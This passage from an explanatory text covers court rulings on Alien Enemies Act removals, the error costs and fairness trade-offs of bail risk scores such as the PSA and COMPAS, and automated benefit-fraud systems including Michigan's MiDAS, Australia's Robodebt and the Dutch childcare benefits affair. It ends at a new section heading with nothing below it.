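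The Supreme Court soon had to enforce its ruling. When the government seemed about to remove another group from northern Texas, the Court stopped it shortly before 1 a.m. on 19 April. On 16 May, in its full opinion in that case, *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, the Court held that about 24 hours' notice, without information on how to contest the removal, "surely does not pass muster". Some lower courts required 14 or 21 days. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the proclamation was lawful or how much notice was due, and sent both questions to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

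On 2 September 2025, a panel of three Fifth Circuit judges found the proclamation unlawful, mainly because the gang's activities did not amount to an invasion or predatory incursion without some military action. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, recounts that the panel also found that the government's revised notice procedure satisfied due process. At the government's request, the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's decision on 30 September.

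Boasberg, meanwhile, ruled on 22 December that the United States had kept enough control over the removed men's imprisonment in El Salvador for him to hear their habeas claims. He relied partly on the $4.7 million in US payments to El Salvador and partly on the prisoner exchange. He also held that all 137 men had received constitutionally inadequate process, which the government had at times not disputed. He did not decide whether any of them belonged to Tren de Aragua, because they had asked only for the chance to argue that they did not.

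Boasberg ordered the government to propose a way of giving the men that chance. It could bring them back or perhaps hold hearings abroad that satisfied due process. He suggested starting from the 2012 ICE directive on returning people after successful appeals. In February 2026, after what he described as the government's refusal to cooperate, he ordered it to arrange and pay for the return of some of the men.

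The full Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot on 13 August 2026 because the government had by then removed all three named petitioners under ordinary immigration law. The court did not answer either of the Supreme Court's questions. No court had certified a class, and the judges declined to substitute five other detainees on appeal, though they left the lower court free to consider it. Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would have upheld the proclamation and the government's procedures anyway.

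Vladeck reads the dismissal as a sign that the government expected to lose in the Supreme Court and wanted to avoid a ruling. He adds that, as far as the public record shows, the government has removed nobody under the Act since 15 March 2025. If so, requiring notice and a hearing was enough to stop the programme, at least while the litigation lasted. The ordinary removals also show that the government could have removed these three petitioners without the Act all along. But no binding decision prevents this administration or a later one from using the proclamation, or the same form, again.

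Two appeals from Boasberg's court were still open in the autumn of 2026. In one, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington had told him to end his contempt inquiry into the March flights. The full court heard the case on 29 September, and many of the judges' questions suggested that they might let him continue, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights* (2026).

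The other appeal concerns the order to bring the men back, so it matters more to them. The Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported to El Salvador prison* (2026) describes the hearing on 25 September. Judge Raymond Randolph suggested that the men already had their remedy, since habeas corpus leads to release and they were free in Venezuela. Their lawyer, Lee Gelernt of the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that release in a country they had fled was no remedy. Judge Harry Edwards thought that Boasberg was only trying to help the men exercise their rights. The judges did not indicate when they would rule. Gelernt's organisation had been in contact with about two-thirds of the 137 men since their release, so more than forty may not know that a court has ruled in their favour.

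## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. If the case ends in a conviction, a judge also decides the sentence. In many courts, the judge sees a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Because the score is a forecast, rather than a claim about what someone already is, like a gang label, its errors are harder to define and much harder to observe.

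### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a points formula simple enough to work out by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists its nine factors, which include age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. Each factor adds points according to how strongly it predicted the outcome in past data. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

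Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years.

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
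| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The pending charge, which nobody has yet proved, adds 3 points to the new-arrest total, whereas a felony conviction would add only 1. Without the pending charge, the defendant's new-arrest score would be 3. If the current arrest were for a violent offence, that accusation would add 2 points to the last column and trigger the violence flag.

Local officials then draw up a grid that matches the scores to conditions of release, such as monthly check-ins. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) says the grid should never include detention or money bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), however, describes a trial in which a formula recommended either a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, which may leave a person who cannot pay in jail. The formula combined the PSA scores with other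 information, including how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction would tolerate.

Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed COMPAS, a commercial program, to help corrections officials plan supervision and treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from 1 to 10. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so defendants cannot check how their scores were calculated.

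### What a false positive means in a forecast

Studies of these tools usually count a false positive when someone with a high rating has no new arrest during the follow-up period, but the rating may still have been correct. If ten people each have a 60 percent chance of a new arrest, about four will have none, even if a calibrated tool gave all ten the right number. But if a judge jails all ten, about four lose their liberty to prevent arrests that would not have happened. For bail, then, a false positive is best understood as a person whom the judge detains but who would not have been arrested if released.

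New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services compared the COMPAS scores of people on probation with their later arrests. It found new arrests among 16.9 percent of people rated low risk, 32.7 percent of those rated medium and 53.8 percent of those rated high. The scores help predict arrest, but more than a third of people with a score of 10, the highest possible, had no new arrest.

An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime, because police arrest some innocent people and many offenders are never caught. The score isn't evidence that the person committed the current offence, either. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will get a very low PSA score.

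### The cost ratio inside a cut-off

Under the threshold formula given earlier, a cut-off of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. Standard machine-learning methods typically make this assumption (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Binary choice with asymmetric loss in a data-rich environment*), and common software packages give both errors the same weight unless the user changes the setting (Russell, 2020, *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*). An analyst who keeps the default is also making a value judgement, but may not notice it.

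Detaining people by risk band also implies a judgment about how bad a needless detention is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. On New York's figures, jailing everyone with a high COMPAS rating would be worthwhile only if the needless detention were at most 1.2 times as bad. For people with a score of 10, the limit is 1.8. If a needless detention were ten times as bad, as Blackstone's ratio suggests, detention would not be worthwhile at any COMPAS score in that study.

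The statistician Richard Berk asks officials to choose the ratio. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) uses a machine-learning model to sort people into three groups: no new arrest, a non-violent arrest or a violent arrest. The data cover 300,000 offenders in a large metropolitan area. The officials responsible for the first court hearings provisionally chose a ratio of 1 to 1.

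The model's forecasts of a violent arrest were wrong 79 percent of the time for white offenders and 77 percent of the time for Black offenders. More than 40 percent of the people in that forecast group had no new arrest of any kind. These error rates are odd for a model that supposedly treats all errors as equally bad. Such a model should forecast the most likely of the three outcomes, which must have at least a one-in-three chance, but the violent arrests it forecast happened only 21 percent of the time for white offenders and 23 percent for Black offenders.

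Berk and Elzarka's ratio compares numbers of errors. They weighted the data so that opposite mistakes would be about equally common. Among white offenders, for instance, the model forecast a non-violent arrest for 6,848 people who had none, and no arrest for 6,454 who had a non-violent one. As DeKay showed for Blackstone's maxim, a ratio of error counts doesn't measure how bad one error is relative to the other. Jailing people on the violent forecast would make sense only if a missed violent arrest were three to four times as bad as a needless detention. The officials may hold that view, but a 1 to 1 ratio of error counts doesn't represent it.

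Berk and Elzarka report the errors, but Russell found that validation reports for risk tools typically give only overall accuracy. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who has a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who has none. A validation report on a youth assessment in Hennepin County, Minnesota, does not mention false positives or false negatives. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.71 in New York, but a court cannot work out from that figure how many people it would jail needlessly, because an AUC does not depend on any cut-off.

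### The errors nobody sees

Unnecessary detention is hard to detect because a jailed person commits no new crime whether or not they would have if released, whereas a mistaken release leads to a new case. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes the tools are supposed to predict.

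Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and jail the other 300. Of those released, 140 are arrested again. The number of needless detentions could be anywhere from 0 to 300, and no one can narrow that range using the court's records.

Selective labels can also corrupt a tool's training data. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that detained people almost always appear in court, because guards bring them. A developer who records them all as successes would train the model to rate the people judges trusted least as the most reliable. Every method for filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

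Using only the released defendants does not solve the problem. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that judges probably act on information that never enters the data. A judge might release one of two men with identical records because his sister came to court and offered him a room. The developer can then learn little from his good behaviour about how the other man would have behaved if released.

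A randomised trial can measure a change in needless detentions without identifying any of them. Suppose judges see scores for a second group of 1,000 similar defendants. They detain 250, which is 50 fewer than in the first group, and 150 of the 750 they release are arrested again, which is ten more. Random assignment makes the number of defendants who would be arrested if released about the same in both groups, so about ten fewer of them are in jail in the second group. Since total detentions fell by 50, needless detentions must have fallen by about 40.

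### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with arrests in the two years after each score. It counted both medium and high ratings as predictions of a new offence because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low ratings.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
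| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who had no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated medium or high risk, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe replied, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race.

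ProPublica also mistakenly kept some people with new arrests in its data whom its own two-year rule should have excluded. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1 to 36.2 percent but barely changes the false positive rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains. With the error rates unchanged, the lower base rate reduces precision from 61 percent to about 52 percent, which means that nearly half of the people with a medium or high rating had no new arrest.

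Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool could have satisfied both sides. Let *p* be a group's base rate. The number of false positives equals the number of true positives multiplied by (1 − precision) / precision, which gives

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of true members flagged

If a tool has the same precision for two groups and flags the same share of people who will be arrested again, its false positive rate must be higher for the group with the higher base rate. If COMPAS had had 61 percent precision in both groups and flagged 63 percent of the people in each who were later arrested, its false positive rates would still have been 43 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

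Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, their average across a group must equal *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who will have a new arrest and *y* the average for everyone else. Then

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

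If *x* is the same in two groups with different base rates, *y* must differ, so harmless people in one group get higher scores on average than in the other. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that courts should not try to equalise false positive rates. When base rates differ and the scores are calibrated, the only way to equalise false positive rates is to use different thresholds for different groups. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) give the example of detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. A white defendant and a Black defendant who both score 5 would then be treated differently despite posing the same risk. Corbett-Davies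 and colleagues also prove that a single threshold, set by the cost of detention, prevents the most crime for that cost.

Long imagines a high score leading to a cash payment instead of jail. Equalising false positive rates would then require Black people to be at higher risk than white people to get the money, which does not seem fair to them.

The false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. Suppose Broward's police arrested another 1,000 Black residents on trivial charges, none of them was arrested again, and COMPAS rated them all low risk. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45 to 29 percent. The same 805 people would still have misleading ratings, and 1,000 more people would have been arrested needlessly.

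These are strong arguments against equal rates as a goal, but Long does not conclude that COMPAS is fair. The tool predicts arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score equally calibrated for arrests exaggerates Black defendants' risk of committing crimes. Berk and Elzarka tried to reduce this problem by dropping past arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion. Their model's error rates were nearly the same for both races. That result is consistent with the proofs because the base rates were also close, with 56 percent of Black offenders and 58 percent of white offenders having no new arrest.

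Unequal false positive rates also show who suffers most if a court sets the threshold too low. In Broward, jailing everyone with a medium or high rating would have detained 45 percent of the Black defendants who were not arrested again and 23 percent of the white ones. Raising the threshold for everyone would protect people in both groups without treating people with equal risk differently. Babii and colleagues instead equalise the rates by giving more weight to false positives for Black defendants. Their method makes the policy choice explicit, but in effect it sets a separate threshold for each race.

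### What *Loomis* allows

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not intended for deciding whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited "the risk assessment tools", along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The sentences included six years of confinement.

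Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that the risk score was based on his membership in a group, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It said he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score inaccurate. The court thought including sex made predictions more accurate for both men and women.

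But the court limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS must also warn judges about the following:

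- The formula is secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about racial disparities.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

The warnings are accurate, but a judge can't use them to work out how much to discount a particular score. Loomis could have checked the answers and corrected the number of arrests, but without the formula he could not have found out whether 12 arrests affected his score more than his age did.

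The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites both the history and the score may be counting the same facts twice. The trial judge in Loomis said he had used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. If so, the score did Loomis no harm, but the decision is a poor guide to cases where the score changes the sentence. Even in those cases, a judge who has listed enough other reasons can always say that the score made no difference.

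### How judges perform with and without scores

The best argument for risk tools is that judges make the same predictions without them, often badly. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that researchers can test an algorithm on a huge number of cases, but nobody can know what one judge would have decided in all of them.

Kleinberg and a different group of colleagues made the best-known comparison of judges with a machine-learning model in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail cases from New York City. To get around selective labels, they relied on some judges releasing more people than others. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour after release was known, and let the model choose which of them to detain until it matched the detention rate of stricter judges. In their simulation, the model could cut missed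 court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

The second figure matters most here, because it suggests that New York was jailing many thousands of people for no benefit. But it was calculated as if the model's choices were final, and in practice judges see a score and decide for themselves.

Field results have been more modest. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who saw PSA recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. That figure overstates the tool's influence, since judges would often have made the same decision without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions in the randomised trial of cash bail described earlier. Following the PSA automatically would generally have produced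 worse decisions than the judges made.

Overriding a risk tool can improve decisions or make them worse. *Man and machine* also discusses a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The better judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. The sample is small, so these results are only suggestive, but a court could use such data to show its judges which of their hunches are unreliable.

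In Virginia, judges changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores, then relied on them less over time, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). They also considered things other than the risk of reoffending, such as a defendant's youth. This can be reasonable because a sentence is partly about blame. Young people have higher scores because they reoffend more often, but many judges also consider them less to blame.

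Risk tools have done better when officials used them to relax restrictions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Philadelphia in which a risk tool reduced the burden on people under supervision without a significant increase in reoffending. In a Virginia study, randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted guidelines based on a risk tool. Their defendants were nearly twice as likely to be released as those at other agencies, and the defendants they released were less risky on average.

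Results also depend on what else the judge knows. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, where a judge makes the first bail decision from a file, without a live hearing. The file contains the charges, the police affidavit, any criminal record search the judge runs and, in some cases, the PSA. Nobody at that stage can ask the defendant whether the record is right, and records do get mixed up. When ProPublica matched defendants to court records by name and date of birth, it found errors in 3.75 percent of a sample of 400.

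### What detention costs

Jailing a defendant for a few weeks to prevent a crime can have effects that last much longer. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention raised the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. It also made defendants less likely to hold a formal job afterwards.

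This comparison is much stronger evidence than the fact that detained people are convicted more often, which could just mean judges detain people with stronger cases against them. It applies to borderline defendants, whom one judge would release and another would detain. A new cut-off would mostly affect the same kind of people.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang also found that detention prevented some crime before trial but had no net effect on crime, because the people detained committed more of it later. If that holds elsewhere, counting only pretrial arrests greatly overstates the benefit of detaining a borderline defendant. In the threshold formula, C_FN falls and C_FP rises, and both changes raise the threshold.

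A needless detention can also make the next one more likely by raising the person's risk score. Suppose an innocent person aged 23 or older with no record pleads guilty to a misdemeanour to get out of jail, and is sentenced to a short jail term, counted as time served. On the next arrest, the conviction adds 1 point to the PSA's new-arrest total and the sentence adds 2. These points raise the scaled score from 1 to 3, even though they result from the original mistake.

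Judges still have incentives to detain too many people. Russell notes that overuse of detention harms separate individuals, while one terrible crime by a released defendant can shake a whole community. A risk tool could correct this imbalance if its reports included an estimate of needless detentions, but most omit one.

Courts also have options between jail and doing nothing. A guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that reminders by letter, phone or text message can improve court appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent. A false positive then means only an unnecessary message, so a court can send reminders to everyone. Under a court settlement, Harris County, Texas, promptly releases most people accused of misdemeanours, apart from listed exceptions, without first predicting what each will do.

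## Automatic penalties for suspected fraud and data mismatches

A bail judge can disregard a risk score, but some benefit agencies have removed this review by a person, so a mismatch between two sets of records leads to a debt and a penalty unless the accused person objects in time. Because these penalties are mostly money, which is easier to give back than months in jail, a low standard of evidence looks safer than it has turned out to be.

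### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program used fixed if-then rules, not machine learning. State law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation that leads to an overpayment, so a finding of fraud requires evidence of the claimant's intent.

*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers for a weekly breakdown, but if an employer didn't supply one, the program spread the quarter's wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Anyone who had worked for part of the quarter and claimed benefits for the rest then seemed to have been earning while claiming.

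The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, three of which produced a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had denied intent: "I needed the money", "Someone else certified (reported) for me" and "Someone else filed my claim for me". A victim of identity theft might well have picked one of the last two.

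Many people never replied. Claimants who had opted for paperless contact got an email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it accused people who had long since stopped claiming and had little reason to log in. Other claimants got letters, and the program kept sending them to addresses where earlier letters had been returned. After 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded anyone who had not replied as having knowingly deceived the agency.

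Not replying to the questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 80 percent of cheats and 60 percent of honest claimants fail to reply, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If 10 percent of recipients are cheats, a failure to reply raises the probability of fraud from 10 percent to 13 percent.

The penalty for a first finding of fraud was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500 and four times if it was $500 or more, plus interest of 1 percent a month. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could seize tax refunds and then wages. Khadija Cole's notice stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and owed $362 for each week, or $4,706 in total. The penalty added $18,824. She argues that the identical weekly figures came from spreading her wages evenly across the weeks. However, she later admitted fraud in a court settlement with the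 agency during her bankruptcy.

### What Michigan's reviews found

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. These numbers are behind the common claim that MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time. They imply a precision of about 7 percent, not a false positive rate of 93 percent.

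Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state finished a larger review in August 2017, which covered findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
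| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Investigators' cases held up better, but the program may have referred stronger cases to them. It is also unclear how many findings were fully automatic. The program decided 64 percent of the cases in this table, yet the agency estimated in a lawsuit that only about 14.8 percent of its findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". The parties used that term inconsistently.

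Most of the people whose findings the state reversed were false positives for fraud but not for overpayment, since they had received money they were not entitled to without meaning to cheat. The state also reversed some findings for lack of proof, without establishing that the person was innocent. Examiners overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, which must have cleared some people who had committed fraud. An interim report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72 percent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to averaged wages. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

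The program's precision may therefore have been somewhat higher than 15 percent, but it was almost certainly far too low to justify the penalty. Suppose that missing a cheat costs the state a $1,000 overpayment, while a wrongful finding takes $5,000 from an innocent person. If we count only the money and ignore deterrence, the cost ratio is 5 and the threshold is 83 percent.

### What the courts gave back

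According to the Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He followed its procedure and protested on time, but it seized his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving the protest. That September it declared its own findings void, and it later returned the money.

The court ruled four to three that people in his position could sue the state for damages over a denial of due process. The state, which had already agreed to review its old fraud findings, then settled Bauserman's class action for $20 million. The settlement received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after he sued. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people were to share the money, and that their lawyer expected all of them to recover more than they had lost. The agency says it wrongly accused far more people,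 roughly 40,000. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the class covered only those who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard.

A federal lawsuit achieved less. The district court saw "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures violated basic due process, but refused to certify a class because claimants had experienced different faults. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and had a chance to appeal months or years before the state took anything. It also reasoned that no earlier case had clearly made such a procedure unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and the dispute over how the agency had delivered them was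 not part of the appeal.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged wages, often over a whole year. The Department of Human Services began pilots in 2015 and continued averaging until 2019. Like MiDAS, the scheme used a fixed calculation. Its software compared the income that benefit recipients declared each fortnight with the annual earnings their employers reported to the tax office. If a recipient could not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given. When that period was a full year, it assigned one 26th to each fortnight, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes.

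Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives a $500 benefit in each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
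| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $50 | $50 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, and the scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, for a total of $6,435. Averaging gets her annual income right but moves half of it into the months when she earned nothing, the only months when she claimed benefits. If her employer had reported the dates of her job, the software would have assigned her $2,000 for each fortnight she worked and found no debt.

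Irregular incomes like hers were common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that more than 80 percent of recipients had periods when their income differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme made recipients disprove the debt. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In the pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online.

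People who replied could also end up with a debt. Some confirmed their annual earnings because the total was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them owed money, but nobody knows how many.

Government lawyers advised the department in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average could not prove them.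 The department followed each decision but continued averaging everyone else's income.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

### Full repayment for a small fault

The Dutch childcare benefits affair began with a risk-scoring algorithm that the tax authority adopted in 2013 to look for fraud. According to Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, the algorithm associated fraud with low-income families and ethnic minorities, and its data included dual nationality.

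Choosing whom to investigate does limited harm if the investigation is fair. In this case, parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why they were suspected or which document was missing. The tax authority also treated the benefit as all or nothing. If a family received €9,000 towards a €10,000 childcare bill but could prove payment of only €800 of its own €1,000 share, the authority could demand back the whole €9,000.

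A parliamentary inquiry criticised an attitude of mistrust that came from assuming 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters. Under that assumption, evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 is enough to justify punishment, even if punishing an innocent person is considered 10 times as bad as missing a fraudster. If the true base rate were 5 percent, the same evidence would leave only a 12 percent probability of fraud.

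As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations, most because of administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It promised compensation, but payments were slow. Gilman also reports that the authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected families in foster care. Some of those placements might have happened anyway, but where a false debt contributed to one, a refund could not restore the time together that the family lost.

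### Why cheap accusations are less accurate

Before Robodebt, Australian officers checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

An agency that has to pay an officer for every check will start with the strongest cases. Once an accusation costs little more than a letter, the agency can pursue weak cases too, and a smaller share of its accusations will be correct. Suppose 60 percent of the 20,000 strongest cases are real overpayments, but only 10 percent of the next 980,000 are. If the agency pursues all of them, it finds 110,000 overpayments instead of 12,000, but it also wrongly accuses 890,000 people instead of 8,000, and its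 precision drops from 60 to 11 percent.

If an agency treats silence as proof of fraud, it may not notice its mistakes. When an innocent person misses the deadline, or pays to end the matter, the agency's accounts record the penalty as money recovered. Gilman reports that the penalties Michigan collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year under MiDAS, an increase that could easily have been mistaken for success.

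Refunds address only part of the harm. In Michigan's interim review, the agency owed a refund in 13 percent of the cases it reversed, often because it had never collected the penalty. But a fraud finding could do damage before anyone paid. Gilman describes people who lost homes or struggled to find work because the finding appeared in background checks, and others who attempted suicide. The number of bankruptcies is uncertain because the article gives both "more than a thousand" and "over 11,000". In 2019 the state was still trying to find about 500 people it owed refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

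The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Australian agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection. That rule would have protected Bauserman's tax refund, but not people who never learned of the accusation and so never disputed it. To protect them, an agency would have to treat silence as a reason to look for more evidence, starting with the employer's weekly records. Employers don't always cooperate, as Michigan found, but an agency with legal powers has a better chance of getting old payroll data than a former employee.

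### The agencies' reasons and the losses from real fraud

Michigan wanted faster and better fraud decisions. One of its contractors, CSG, also recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so their reluctance may have been justified. Australia mainly wanted to save money. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching, but the savings fell short.

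Fraud losses can be enormous. Gilman cites a federal estimate that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of benefits paid. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reports that an audit found more than $6 billion in overpayments on claims the state should have flagged for review as potentially fraudulent. Some of those overpayments may not have been fraud, but an agency that ignored losses this large would be failing the public.

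Organised criminals using stolen identities committed much of the pandemic fraud, and averaging an honest worker's wages does not catch them. An identity check before the first payment is more useful. It can also flag people on weaker evidence, because a false positive delays payment, and staff can end the delay once the person proves who they are. The delay still has to be short, since a newly unemployed person may have no savings.

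Workers also sued the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency over how it recovered pandemic overpayments, alleging that it had made people repay benefits before it resolved their appeals. In 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

### Lists of suspected noncitizens

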